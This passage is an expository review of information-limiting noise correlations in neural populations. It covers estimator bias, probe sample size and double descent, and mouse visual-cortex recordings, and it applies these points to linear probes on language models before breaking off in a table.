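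This limits what one can infer from the sign of a correlation. Two neurons have a positive signal correlation when the stimulus moves their responses in the same direction. *The sign rule and beyond* (Hu, Zylberberg and Shea-Brown, 2013) proves that noise correlations always help if their sign is opposite to that of the signal correlation for every pair of neurons. Its proof that matching signs are harmful covers only very weak correlations. In the 60/40 population, the signs match in 52% of pairs, yet the noise correlation of 0.1 still helps.

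*Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects in neighbouring cells of a rat's retina. The cells had positive noise correlations under every stimulus, and these generally reduced information when the retina viewed a flickering checkerboard. When it viewed moving disks, the noise correlations were as strong as the signal correlations and had the same sign, yet they increased information. Mahuas and colleagues measured mutual information, which includes information that a linear readout would miss. In a two-neuron model, they found that even differential correlations increase mutual information once they are strong enough, although they always reduce Fisher information. So a ceiling on a linear readout is not necessarily a ceiling on all the information the neurons encode.

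### Adding up the noise components

Thompson's sum over principal components can account for all of these linear cases. Separating the length of δ from its direction gives

d′² = |δ|²cos²θ₁/λ₁ + |δ|²cos²θ₂/λ₂ + … ,

where θᵢ is the angle between δ and component i. Each cos²θᵢ is the share of the squared signal that lies along component i, and the shares add up to 1.

Moosavi and colleagues work out how this sum behaves when the neurons are a random sample from a fixed population. Each new neuron adds its own squared shift and variance, so |δ|² and the total noise variance both grow in proportion to N, and no component's variance λᵢ can keep growing faster than N. If λᵢ grows in proportion to N, it cancels the growth of |δ|², and component i adds only a limited amount to d′² even if it contains the whole signal. If λᵢ grows more slowly, the component's contribution grows without limit unless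 its share of the signal shrinks fast enough.

In the 60/40 population, the common fluctuation is one component with variance 0.9 + 0.1N and 4% of the squared signal. The other N − 1 components each have variance 0.9 and together contain the remaining 96%. With 1,000 neurons, the common component has a variance of about 101 and contributes 0.016 to d′², while the other 999 together contribute 42.7.

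A ceiling therefore requires a component whose variance grows in proportion to N, and it also requires the signal along all the slower-growing components to become negligible. If the variance of those components stays at 0.9, their combined share of the signal must fall at least as fast as 1/N. In the population whose shifts varied by 3%, this share was only 0.1%, but it didn't shrink as neurons were added, so d′² eventually rose instead of levelling off.

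A probe restricted to a fixed number of leading components will have a ceiling whenever those components' variances grow in proportion to N, even if the full population has none. Moosavi and colleagues observed this kind of false ceiling when they applied a dimension-reduction method to simulated activity whose information had no limit.

Information in the small components is also easily lost to added noise. Adding private noise of variance 1 to every neuron raises every λᵢ by 1, which hardly changes the large λᵢ but more than doubles the small ones. With 1,000 neurons, this noise lowers d′² from 44.4 to 21.1 when the concept raises half the neurons and lowers half, but only from 0.396 to 0.393 when the concept raises them all.

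In *Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (2016), Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues compared two simulated populations of 100 neurons with the same response curves and the same amount of information. One had differential correlations (shared noise along δ), and the other had shared noise at an angle to δ. When the next stage of processing added private noise, the population with differential correlations kept more of its information. Noise along δ lowers the information in a population, but private noise added later removes relatively little of what remains.

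### What one more neuron adds

Moosavi and colleagues also derive the exact gain from adding a neuron. Let I_N be the separability of the first N neurons, and let c now be the list of their covariances with the new one. The gain is

I_{N+1} − I_N = (δ_new − δᵀΣ⁻¹c)²/ω,

where δ_new is the shift that the concept causes in the new neuron, and ω is the variance left over after the existing neurons have predicted the new one's noise as well as they can.

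The term δᵀΣ⁻¹c is the shift one would predict for the new neuron by treating the concept's effect on the existing neurons as if it were noise. If the actual shift matches this prediction, the new neuron adds nothing, even if it responds strongly to the concept. Any difference from the prediction, in either direction, increases d′². In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.8, the first neuron shifts by 1, so the predicted shift for the second is 0.8. An actual shift of 1 differs from the prediction by 0.2 and adds 0.11 to d′², while a shift of 0 differs by 0.8 and adds 1.78.

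Adding a neuron that does not respond to the concept can improve a readout far more than adding one that does. Suppose 1,000 neurons have pairwise correlations of 0.1 and the concept raises each neuron's response by 0.2, so that d′² is 0.396. Their responses predict a shift of 0.198 in the next neuron. If that neuron also shifts by 0.2, it adds about 0.0000035 to d′². If it shares the common fluctuation but does not respond to the concept, it adds 0.044, more than 10,000 times as much. A thousand such neurons would raise d′² to about 22, because the readout could use them to measure the common fluctuation and subtract it. Moosavi and colleagues cite recordings from rodents and primates in which neurons without any stimulus preference improved a readout.

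A fitted probe may thus put large weights on neurons unrelated to the concept. Fitting it on only the most responsive neurons could create a ceiling that the whole layer doesn't have.

### Ceilings when the noise follows power laws

In the examples so far, one component grew with the population and all the others had the same variance. Recordings of large neural populations usually show a gradual decline in variance from the first component to the last. Moosavi and colleagues describe this decline with an exponent α. For the leading components in a sample of N neurons,

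λᵢ ∝ N/i^(1+α).

The variance at any fixed rank, such as the first or the tenth, grows in proportion to N, and a larger α means a steeper decline from one rank to the next. The variance at a fixed fraction of the ranking, such as the median, instead shrinks slowly, as N^(−α). The total variance can still grow in proportion to N because the series 1/i^(1+α) has a finite sum when α is positive.

If α is 0, the leading variances grow more slowly than N. Information then has no ceiling, whatever the direction of δ.

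A second exponent, γ, describes how the signal is spread across the components:

cos²θᵢ ∝ λᵢ^γ.

When γ is 0, every component has an equal share of the signal. The larger γ is, the more the signal concentrates in the noisiest components. Substituting both power laws into the sum for d′² makes the N in each leading term cancel, so the component at rank i contributes an amount proportional to

1/i^((1+α)(γ−1)).

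A sum of this kind has a finite total only if the exponent is greater than 1. There is therefore a ceiling only when γ exceeds the critical value

γc = (2 + α)/(1 + α).

Moosavi and colleagues show that including the rest of the spectrum gives the same condition. For 1 ≤ γ < γc, information grows as N raised to the power 2 − γ − α(γ − 1), an exponent that falls from 1 at γ = 1 to 0 at γc. At γ = γc, information grows as log N. Because γc lies between 1.5 and 2 for α between 0 and 1, a signal can be weighted substantially toward the noisiest directions without creating a ceiling. Moosavi and colleagues estimate that γ is below γc in the mouse's visual cortex.

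The boundary is mathematically sharp but might be hard to see in data. If α is 0.5, γc is about 1.67. With γ at 1.6, d′² has no ceiling, but once the population is large, ten times as many neurons raise it by only about 26%. With γ at 1.7, d′² has a ceiling, but even a million neurons would reach only about half of it if the power laws held at every rank. The two populations would be quite similar in practice, and telling them apart requires assuming that the power laws hold far beyond the largest recording.

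### Why a ceiling under subsampling implies differential correlations

This theory doesn't refer to differential correlations, but they are the only possible source of a ceiling for a growing sample from a fixed population, as the proof by Moosavi and colleagues shows.

Suppose I_N rises toward a ceiling I∞ and is below it for every finite N. Subtract a differential term with ε = 1/I∞ from the covariance, leaving

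Σ₀ = Σ − δδᵀ/I∞.

If Σ₀ is a valid covariance matrix, then Σ contains differential correlations of that size. To be valid, Σ₀ must give every possible readout w a positive variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (wᵀδ)² is at most (wᵀΣw)·I_N, so

wᵀΣ₀w ≥ (wᵀΣw)(1 − I_N/I∞).

The right-hand side is positive because I_N is below I∞.

The proof depends on subsampling because adding neurons to an existing sample can never reduce I_N, so I_N must approach its limit from below. If each N instead refers to a different population, information can start above the limit and fall toward it, and the subtraction no longer leaves a valid covariance. Moosavi and colleagues give the example of a brain that grows new neurons. The proof also does not cover separately trained networks of different widths, because each width is a different population.

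The theorem doesn't identify the physical cause of a ceiling, such as an error inherited from an earlier stage. Finding a differential term in a single recording also doesn't establish that a ceiling exists. At any one N, the same argument lets us subtract εδδᵀ for every ε below 1/I_N, even in a population whose information grows without limit. A ceiling exists only if the same positive ε works for every N, and a recording covers only a limited range of N.

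## Simulations: how too few examples distort the measurement

The theory so far uses the exact values of δ and Σ. A researcher has to estimate both from a limited number of labelled examples, and for 1,000 neurons Σ alone has 500,500 distinct entries. Putting the estimates into the formula for d′² gives a value that is too high on average, while fitting a probe and testing it on new examples gives one that is too low. Both errors grow with the number of neurons, so the first can hide a real ceiling and the second can make performance appear to level off when the population has no ceiling.

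### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

Suppose each class has T examples. Let δ̂ be the difference between the two sample averages and S the average of the two sample covariances. The plug-in estimate is δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂. Both δ̂ and S are correct on average, but the formula squares δ̂ and inverts S, and each step biases the estimate upward.

A neuron that doesn't respond to the concept will still have an estimated shift slightly above or below zero, and the square of either is positive. The estimated shift is the difference between two averages, each with variance σ²/T, so its variance is 2σ²/T. Divided by the neuron's noise variance σ², this adds 2/T to the estimate. N neurons add 2N/T, whether or not they are correlated.

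Inversion introduces bias even with a single variance. If its estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average is 1, but the average of the reciprocals is 1.33. With many neurons, S underestimates the variance in some directions and overestimates it in others, and S⁻¹ gives the most weight to the directions where the estimate is too low. Suppose the neurons are independent with variance 1, so the true variance is 1 in every direction. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, the variances along the principal components of S range from about (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = N/2T is the number of neurons per example. For 1,000 neurons and 4,000 examples, that is 0.25 to 2.25. If the noise is Gaussian, S⁻¹ is too large on average by a factor of (2T − 2)/(2T − N − 3).

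Kanitscheider and colleagues undo both biases. In terms of d′², their corrected estimate is

δ̂ᵀS⁻¹δ̂ × (2T − N − 3)/(2T − 2) − 2N/T.

Suppose N is 1,000, T is 2,000 and the true d′² is 4. The error in δ̂ adds 1, and the inversion multiplies the resulting 5 by 1.334, so the plug-in estimate averages about 6.7. That corresponds to an accuracy of 90.2%, when the best possible is 84.1%. If the neurons carried no information, the plug-in estimate would still average 1.3.

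The corrected estimate averages 4, though any one dataset will give a somewhat different value. Kanitscheider and colleagues also derive its variance, which in the same notation is

2/(2T − N − 5) × [d′⁴ + 4(2T − 3)d′²/T + 4N(2T − 3)/T²].

In the example this gives a standard deviation of 0.19, so 4,000 examples are plenty for 1,000 neurons once the bias is gone.

*Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex* (2026) extends the correction to classes of unequal size, T₁ and T₂. The sum T₁ + T₂ replaces 2T, and the amount to subtract becomes N(T₁ + T₂)/(T₁T₂). If only 200 of the 4,000 examples contained the concept, the amount to subtract would be 5.3 instead of 1. The size of the rarer class matters most, which is a problem for concepts such as harmful requests, where one class may be much harder to collect.

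### Why a tested probe scores too low

Cross-validation, which fits the probe on some examples and tests it on the rest, is the usual way to avoid an inflated estimate. But the fitted weights differ from the optimal Σ⁻¹δ, so the probe separates new examples less well than the best linear readout.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, calculated how much less well for a probe with weights S⁻¹δ̂ and Gaussian noise. With equally common classes, large N and T, and N below 2T, their error rate corresponds to a separability on new examples of

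d′⁴(1 − γ)/(d′² + 4γ).

In the example, this is 2.4, or an accuracy of 78.1%. So the same 4,000 examples can produce an estimate of 6.7 or 2.4 when the true value is 4. Cross-validation does slightly worse than this because it sets some examples aside for testing.

The table applies these formulas to two populations, with T fixed at 2,000. In the first, every neuron adds 0.004 to d′² and there is no ceiling. The second is the earlier population with a ceiling of 4.

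| Neurons | No ceiling: true d′² | Plug-in | New examples | Ceiling of 4: true d′² | Plug-in | New examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 8.0 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 11.6 | 1.2 |
| 3,000 | 12.0 | 60.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 27.6 | 0.5 |

In the population without a ceiling, the tested probe's performance levels off and then declines, even though the true value rises in a straight line. Its accuracy stays between 80.7% and 81.4% from 1,500 to 2,500 neurons, which is easy to mistake for a ceiling. For any population whose d′² grows linearly, this false plateau is centred where the number of neurons, N, equals the number of examples, T, so doubling the examples would move it to twice as many neurons. In the population with a ceiling, the plug-in estimate rises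 faster and faster, even though the true value levels off.

### How the two methods compare in simulations

Kanitscheider and colleagues compared the corrected estimate with a cross-validated decoder on simulated neurons, for which they could calculate the true information. Each of the 50 neurons responded most strongly to stripes at a particular orientation. Random noise in the image's pixels gave the neurons shared variability that limited information, and each neuron added its own noise. The task was to distinguish two orientations seven degrees apart. The researchers varied the number of trials per orientation from 50 to 4,000 and ran 200 simulated experiments for each number.

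With 250 trials, the corrected estimate was within 11% of the true value and the decoder was within 24%. The decoder needed 1,000 trials to match the corrected estimate's accuracy at 250. To reach 90% of the true information, it needed about 25 trials per neuron, or 1,250 in total.

This is probably partly because the decoder used only about a third of the trials to fit its weights. It used another third to decide when to stop fitting, to avoid overfitting, and the last third to measure performance. By the formula of Cheng and colleagues, a probe with a true d′² of 4 needs about 9.5 training examples per class for every neuron to reach 90% of that value. If only a third of the data were used for fitting, it would need about 28 in total. Kanitscheider and colleagues also tried two decoders that penalise large weights instead of stopping early, and neither was systematically better.

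The shuffled control needs its own correction. It has no correlations to estimate, so the plug-in value is the sum of δ̂ᵢ²/sᵢ², where sᵢ² is the estimated variance of neuron i. The correction multiplies this sum by (T − 2)/(T − 1) and subtracts 2N/T. For 1,000 neurons and T = 2,000, the plug-in bias is therefore about 1 for shuffled data, compared with 2.7 for the original data in the worked example. Comparing the uncorrected values would make shared variability look less harmful than it is. Using a decoder for the comparison is also a problem, because in the simulations its disadvantage was even larger on shuffled data, where small errors in the weights lost more of the information.

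### When the correction works

S has an inverse only if T is above (N + 2)/2, and the variance of the corrected estimate becomes infinite when T falls to (N + 5)/2. When T is between (N + 5)/2 and N, the estimate exists but may be less accurate than a decoder. With the 50 images per class that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used for training, the correction would fail beyond about 94 neurons. For a layer in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, it would need at least 1,795 examples per class, and preferably twice that.

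The derivation also assumes Gaussian noise, but the correction still worked on simulated neurons that produced spike counts, which aren't Gaussian. The correction was also stable on recordings from 52 neurons in a macaque's V1, until Kanitscheider and colleagues shortened the time window to the point where the average neuron fired 0.07 spikes per trial and 19% of trials contained no spikes. The estimate was then biased when there were few trials. Artificial neurons whose activations are mostly zero might cause a similar bias.

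Datasets for language models often break another assumption, that the examples are independent. In Wu and Wei's truth dataset, each true sentence has a false twin on the same topic, so subtracting one class average from the other cancels much of the variation in topic. The error in δ̂ is then smaller than the correction assumes, and subtracting the full 2N/T would give too low a value. Drawing only one sentence from each pair would avoid this.

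### Why a probe can get worse as neurons are added

An unregularised probe falls to chance as the number of neurons approaches the total number of examples, 2T, because the smallest variance in S is far too low. With 3,240 independent neurons of variance 1 and 4,000 examples, S contains a direction with an apparent variance of only about 0.01. The probe divides by this variance, so it gives the direction about 100 times the weight it should have. This weighting works well on the training examples, which have almost no noise in that direction, but poorly on new examples, where the noise has its full variance of 1.

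Above 2T neurons, S has no inverse, so the pseudo-inverse is usually used instead. It leaves out directions in which the training examples don't vary, and the smallest of the remaining variances grow again as neurons are added. If the neurons have independent noise of equal variance and the true d′² stays at 4, accuracy with 4,000 examples falls from 78% at 1,000 neurons to 50% at 4,000, then recovers to 61% at 8,000.

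Machine learning researchers call this pattern "double descent", because the error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Loog, Viering and Mey (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, trace experimental demonstrations back to 1989, long before the pattern had that name. *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) finds it in logistic regression too, with a peak whose position depends on the data. A dip in a probe's curve is therefore a reason to check the number of examples before looking for an explanation in the network.

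### What regularisation costs

Regularisation can remove the peak. The most common kind, ridge, adds a constant λ to every neuron's variance before inverting S, which stops any direction from looking almost noiseless. In the calculations by Cheng and colleagues, a λ of 0.0001 only lowered the peak, while a λ of 1 eliminated it. *What causes the test error?* (2020) cites a proof that ridge with the best λ can eliminate the peak in a linear regression model.

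But ridge also reduces the probe's use of low-variance directions, which often let it cancel shared noise. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.8, where only the first responds to the concept, the optimal readout has a d′² of 2.78. Adding λ = 1 lowers this to 1.92, even if Σ is known exactly. In the 60/40 population, the same λ lowered d′² by less than 0.1%. How much a regularised probe misses depends on which directions carry the signal, and the researcher usually doesn't know this. Moosavi and colleagues warn that ignoring or regularising the low-variance directions can lead to wrong conclusions about whether information has a limit.

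A related method, shrinkage, replaces S with a weighted average of S and a simpler matrix, usually a multiple of the identity. This pulls all the estimated variances toward their mean, and a weight of 0.5 moves each one halfway. The result always has an inverse, but *Covariance Estimation* (2012) notes that the identity can be a severely biased target if the true covariance is very different from it. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) finds that the method hardly helps when the true variances are widely spread and examples are fairly plentiful, and proposes moving each variance by a different amount. Moosavi and colleagues estimate these amounts by drawing artificial datasets from a trial covariance and adjusting that covariance until the artificial data show the same distorted variances as the real data.

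Neither method yields an unbiased d′² for a whole layer. The correction by Kanitscheider and colleagues no longer applies once S has been altered, so one has to test the regularised probe on new examples, and its expected performance is at most that of the optimal readout. The other method applies the correction to random subsets of neurons small enough for the available examples. This gives unbiased values at those sizes, but Moosavi and colleagues point out that one can't infer from them what happens in larger populations.

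Having too few examples is a practical problem for probes on language models. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained a probe on 2,625 examples in a space of 5,376 dimensions. The score of a related probe rose from 0.39 to 0.62 and then 0.75 as its training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and 852, so the first two scores weren't limits of the model.

To measure how many labels a probe needs, Wu and Wei trained probes on between 32 and a million labels. On the truth task, their probe that reads all layers needed about 8,200 labels on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to get halfway from chance-level error to its final error, but only 240 on the largest. Larger models have wider layers, so the number of dimensions alone can't determine how many labels a probe needs. According to the fitted curves, 1,000 labels would give an error (1 − AUROC) of about 0.46 on the smallest model and 0.14 on the largest,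 compared with the 0.18 and 0.056 mentioned earlier for a million labels. Many publicly available safety datasets have too few labels for the probe's performance to level off.

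## Recordings: does information in the visual cortex saturate?

Theory can't determine whether the information in a real population of neurons has a ceiling, and for decades recordings were too small to reveal one. Since 2020, several groups have recorded hundreds to tens of thousands of neurons at once in mouse V1. Two of them concluded that information about a grating (a striped pattern) levels off as the number of neurons grows. A third found that it did not level off within the range they recorded, and a 2026 reanalysis of that group's data concluded that it would keep growing without limit.

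All of these groups used two-photon calcium imaging, in which neurons contain a protein that glows more brightly when they fire, and a laser microscope tracks the brightness of each cell. This adds measurement noise, but most of it should be independent from cell to cell. Independent noise increases the number of neurons needed to approach a ceiling but does not create one.

### A plateau near 1,000 neurons

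Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, used a microscope with 16 laser beams to image 4 square millimetres of cortex, enough to span V1. They recorded 1,031 to 2,191 neurons in each of five awake mice, which watched moving gratings tilted 30 degrees left or right of vertical. Running affects responses in V1, so the researchers analysed only the 217 to 332 trials per grating in which the mouse was almost still.

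They had five to ten times fewer trials than neurons, so they could not estimate the full covariance matrix. Instead, they used partial least squares, which finds directions in which activity varies together with the stimulus label, and kept five directions. They then calculated d′² for random subsets of neurons. It rose linearly with the number of neurons in the shuffled control, but levelled off at around 1,000 neurons in the real data.

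With all the recorded neurons, d′² ranged from 8.7 to 33.6 across mice. If the noise is Gaussian, these values correspond to accuracies of 93% and 99.8%, so a plot of accuracy would have shown little difference between the real and shuffled data.

The researchers also fitted the saturating curve derived earlier. With their average fitted value, a population reaches half its ceiling at about 530 neurons, 66% at 1,000, 81% at 2,191 and 95% at 10,000. The curve therefore flattens strongly at the "plateau" but is still rising, and even the largest recording was about a fifth below the fitted ceiling.

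The structure of the noise fits the theory of information-limiting correlations. Two or three noise components grew in proportion to the number of neurons. The largest was about ten times the size of any other, but nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two average responses, so it hardly affected the readout. The third largest was the most closely aligned with that difference. Rumyantsev and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the noise fluctuations were in directions that did not impair the readout.

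A readout that ignored correlations also did nearly as well as the optimal one. We would expect this if the main obstacle is noise along δ, which no weighting can remove. It could also happen if the analysis had already discarded the directions that a better readout would use to cancel noise.

### Extrapolating from 300 neurons

Kafashan and colleagues recorded fewer neurons but had more trials of each stimulus per neuron. In 16 sessions with four mice, they recorded 273 to 386 neurons while the mice watched low-contrast gratings drift in eight directions. They had at least as many trials per direction as neurons, so they could use the bias-corrected estimate of information without reducing the number of dimensions.

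Information grew more slowly than in the shuffled control, but slower growth doesn't imply a ceiling. To test for one, the study compared a model in which information grew linearly without limit with one in which it followed the saturating curve. It fitted both models to the gain from each added neuron instead of the total, because totals for different population sizes share data and so have correlated errors.

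The saturating model fit better than the linear model in almost all comparisons between directions 45 degrees apart, though sometimes by a narrow margin. In the example presented in detail, the saturating model scored −531.59 and the linear model −529.25 on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, which estimates how well a model would predict new data (lower is better). On the criterion's usual scale, that difference of 2.34 favours the saturating model by only about three to one. The consistency across sessions is stronger evidence than any single comparison, and the same test favoured linear growth in the shuffled data. However, a better fit than a straight line doesn't rule out a curve that bends but keeps rising.

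For their second test, they plotted the reciprocal of information against 1/N and extended the fitted line to 1/N = 0, where a positive value implies that information has a ceiling. The value was significantly above zero in every session, and the straight-line fits had an average R² of 0.999.

Kafashan and colleagues estimate that reaching 95% of the information ceiling would take tens of thousands of neurons, or conservatively about 48,000. Mouse V1 has between 283,000 and 655,500 neurons, but only part of it responds to a grating of limited size. They estimate that this part contains one to ten times as many neurons as required.

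These figures and the plateau at 1,000 neurons refer to different points on the curve. The fit by Rumyantsev and colleagues also implies that reaching 95% of the estimated maximum information takes 10,000 neurons. The groups differ more in how far they had to extrapolate. If reaching 95% takes 48,000 neurons, a typical recording of 329 neurons contained about 12% of the estimated maximum.

If the ceiling reflects limited information from the eye, a clearer stimulus should raise it. Kafashan and colleagues tested this in two more mice by increasing the contrast of the gratings from 10% to 25%. In four sessions, the recorded neurons carried significantly more information at high contrast for most pairs of directions, and the estimated ceiling also rose in three of those sessions. This is consistent with a limit from the input. But a curve without a ceiling could also rise at higher contrast,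 and fitting the saturating formula to that curve would then give a higher estimated ceiling.

They also checked whether a small group of specialised neurons carried most of the information. The best 30% of neurons for any one pair of directions provided 90% of the information in the recording about that pair, but only about 55% for a neighbouring pair. No subset worked well for all directions, so uninformative neurons probably didn't distort the estimated ceiling much.

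### Neurons far more precise than the mouse

Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons in V1 and higher visual areas. A readout's threshold for detecting a difference in orientation was 0.35 degrees in V1 and 0.37 degrees in the higher areas. Mice trained by another laboratory could distinguish gratings only if they differed by at least about 29 degrees.

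The threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of information, so a threshold about 80 times finer requires nearly 7,000 times as much information. Differences in stimuli and arousal could not explain the gap. Nor could variability in V1 explain the variability of the mice's choices in a discrimination task. Stringer and colleagues concluded that later stages of processing, not noise in the visual cortex, limit what mice perceive.

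Rumyantsev and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They showed five more mice gratings tilted 6 degrees to either side of vertical, and estimated that d′ levels off at about 2.5. Scaling this down to a d′ of 1 gives a tilt of 2.4 degrees either way. Behavioural measurements of mouse visual acuity predict 2.3 degrees, although the researchers call such close agreement "probably fortuitous".

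The disagreement is partly about the mice's behaviour. Kafashan and colleagues list published direction thresholds of 6.6 degrees, 10 to 20 degrees and 30 to 40 degrees, from experiments with different stimuli and tasks. A neural threshold can therefore match behaviour or greatly exceed it, depending on the experiment used for comparison.

The neural measurements differ greatly as well. A d′ of 2.5 for gratings 12 degrees apart corresponds to information of 0.043 per squared degree. If a threshold of 0.35 degrees means that the readout is right 75% of the time at that distance from the boundary, the information is about 3.7 per squared degree, 85 times as much. Even if information grew linearly with the number of neurons, going from 2,000 to 20,000 would raise it only tenfold, so the stimuli or the analysis must account for the rest. Rumyantsev and colleagues suggest that larger stimuli raise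 d′ because the responding neurons then share less of their input. If so, a ceiling measured with one grating doesn't apply to V1 in general.

Marius Pachitariu, who worked on the 50,000-neuron study, attributes the conflict to the smaller populations in the other studies. With more neurons and more stimuli, he says in Janelia's *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups*, "you can measure finer differences". Kafashan and colleagues instead attribute it to slower scanning. The larger recordings scanned each neuron about 3 times a second instead of 30, which adds private noise and so makes information level off at a larger population size.

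The comparison with behaviour can't determine whether V1 has a ceiling, because a mouse might ignore most of the information in V1 either way. Smith and Parker (2021), in *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information*, recorded from V1 and a later visual area, V4, while two macaques looked for the one patch out of four that changed in depth. Within each area, neurons with similar depth preferences had stronger noise correlations, on a timescale of 20 to 30 milliseconds. Fluctuations in these correlations just before the change were associated with how accurately the monkey responded. Correlations of this kind could limit information, but the sessions yielded only about 10 to 33 usable V1 units on average, too few to show a ceiling.

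### Similar curves outside the visual cortex

The saturating curve also fits recordings from the hippocampus, where many neurons respond when an animal is in a particular place. Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022), in *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity limit the accuracy of hippocampal spatial representations*, recorded 151 to 497 neurons per session while 12 mice ran along a 120-centimetre track. Across 110 sessions, linear classifiers located the mouse with a median error of 9.4 centimetres. Shuffling reduced the median error to 5.2 centimetres.

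They estimate from the fitted curves that correlations limit accuracy to about 10 centimetres, roughly the length of a mouse, and that accuracy approaches this limit with 346 to 1,402 neurons. The upper end of that range is nearly three times the number of neurons in their largest recording. Correlations limited information less in mice whose neurons had more varied response curves, as the theory of varied populations predicts.

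In these hippocampal recordings, noise includes any differences in speed or posture between runs that affect the neurons. An experimenter can show exactly the same grating hundreds of times, but a mouse never runs through the same place in exactly the same way. Some of the shared variability may therefore come from the behaviour and not from the hippocampus. In this respect the recordings are closer to those from an artificial network.

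Bartolo and colleagues (2020) recorded hundreds of neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex and found that information about the direction of an eye movement also grew sublinearly with the number of neurons. Kafashan and colleagues note that those population size estimates are similar to their own. Bartolo and colleagues used only two directions, so they couldn't test whether a small set of neurons would work for many directions.

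These results make it unlikely that sublinear growth occurs only in mouse V1. They aren't independent evidence for the ceiling, because their extrapolations use the same saturating formula.

### No ceiling in a reanalysis of five mice

Moosavi and colleagues avoided that formula. They reanalysed Stringer and colleagues' recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The mice had watched stationary gratings with orientations between 43 and 47 degrees, with about 1,000 trials per degree. Moosavi and colleagues split the trials at 45 degrees into two classes of 1,855 to 2,654 trials each.

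For each population size, they drew 200 random subsets and measured each noise component's variance and its alignment with the signal. Both followed power laws. In the example mouse, the exponent γ, which describes how strongly the signal concentrates in the noisiest components, was 1.42. Information would saturate only if γ were above 1.86. The power laws imply that information grows with the number of neurons, N, as N to the power 0.517, which is roughly the square root. Doubling the population would raise information by 43% at any size, and ten times as many neurons would reduce the orientation threshold by about 45%.

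The reanalysis agrees with Rumyantsev and colleagues that the noisiest components overlap with the signal and that their noise grows in proportion to the number of neurons. Unlike them, it finds that enough of the signal also lies along the many smaller components, where the noise grows more slowly, for a readout to be able to keep gaining information.

Small components are the hardest to measure, because a limited number of trials makes their variance look too low. Moosavi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with corrections for this and for errors in the estimated signal. The average γ across the five mice became 1.26, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the average critical value became 1.91. Every mouse remained below its critical value. The rate of growth is less certain than the conclusion that information keeps growing. With the corrected averages, the same formula gives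 an exponent of about 0.71, so doubling the population would increase information by 64% instead of 43%.

They also rescaled each neuron's activity, for example by dividing it by its standard deviation. This cannot change the information available to a linear readout, because the readout can rescale its weights to compensate, but it can change the noise spectrum. After rescaling, the variances declined slowly enough from one component to the next that every variance would grow more slowly than N. In that case, the information has no ceiling, whatever the signal's direction. This check doesn't depend on γ, but it uses the same recordings and assumes that the pattern continues in larger populations.

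### Whether five dimensions are enough

The reanalysis challenges the plateau at 1,000 neurons because the analysis that found it reduced each recording to five dimensions. The same method produced a false ceiling in the simulations by Moosavi and colleagues.

The 60/40 population from earlier shows how this can happen. With two classes, the first direction that partial least squares finds is the mean difference. In that population, a readout restricted to the mean difference has a ceiling that the optimal readout doesn't. A second direction would remove this false ceiling if δ and Σ were known exactly, because the noise has only one shared fluctuation to cancel. A readout may need far more than five directions when the noise has hundreds of components of gradually declining size.

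Rumyantsev and colleagues anticipated some of these concerns. Keeping more than five dimensions lowered d′ in their data, and a regularised readout without dimensionality reduction gave similar results. They also checked that d′ approached a stable value as they used more trials, and that their method worked with simulated fluctuations shared by all neurons.

The first two checks are weaker than they seem. With about 300 trials per grating, extra dimensions can lower measured performance even if they contain information, and regularisation makes the readout rely less on the low-variance directions that the dispute is about.

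The shuffled control confirms that the method doesn't flatten every curve, but not that it finds the information in correlated data. Shuffling removes the correlations, so the noise is no longer concentrated in particular combinations of neurons. A readout close to the mean difference then works well, and five dimensions are enough to show linear growth.

The recordings by Kafashan and colleagues suggest how much information reducing the number of dimensions can lose. The team ranked the principal components of the noise by variance. The leading components that accounted for 90% of the variance contained only 59% of the information, and it took 87% of all components to reach 90% of the information. Partial least squares chooses its directions differently, so these percentages don't apply directly to the five-dimensional analysis. But they were measured with enough trials to estimate the whole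 covariance matrix, and they show that information is spread widely over components with little variance.

The same objection may apply to other evidence for saturation. Rumyantsev and colleagues used regularised regression on public recordings by Stringer and colleagues and found that d′ reached a plateau there too. With 20,000 neurons and a few thousand trials, a tested readout can easily level off because it has too few examples.

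### What a well-fitting curve can establish

The estimate of tens of thousands of neurons depends on the saturating formula, though not on dimension reduction. Moosavi and colleagues object that a good fit to that formula can't show that there is a ceiling.

An earlier example supports them. The uniformly correlated population whose shifts varied by only 3% has no ceiling. Yet between 10 and 330 neurons, the reciprocal of d′² is almost exactly a straight line in 1/N (R² above 0.99), and extending that line gives a false ceiling of about 0.4. Kafashan and colleagues acknowledge that information might resume linear growth after an initial slowdown. They consider this unlikely, but say that only recording every neuron in the population could rule it out.

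Stringer and colleagues also extrapolated, using a curve that approaches a fixed error as the number of neurons grows. They regarded the resulting limit on precision as conservative, and saw no clear saturation in the range they recorded.

The table compares what three of the fitted curves predict for a tenfold increase in neurons. It uses the average fit for the first study, the conservative estimate of 48,000 neurons for the second, and the example mouse for the third.

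| Factor by which information grows | 200 to 2,000 neurons | 2,000 to 20,000 | 20,000 to 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
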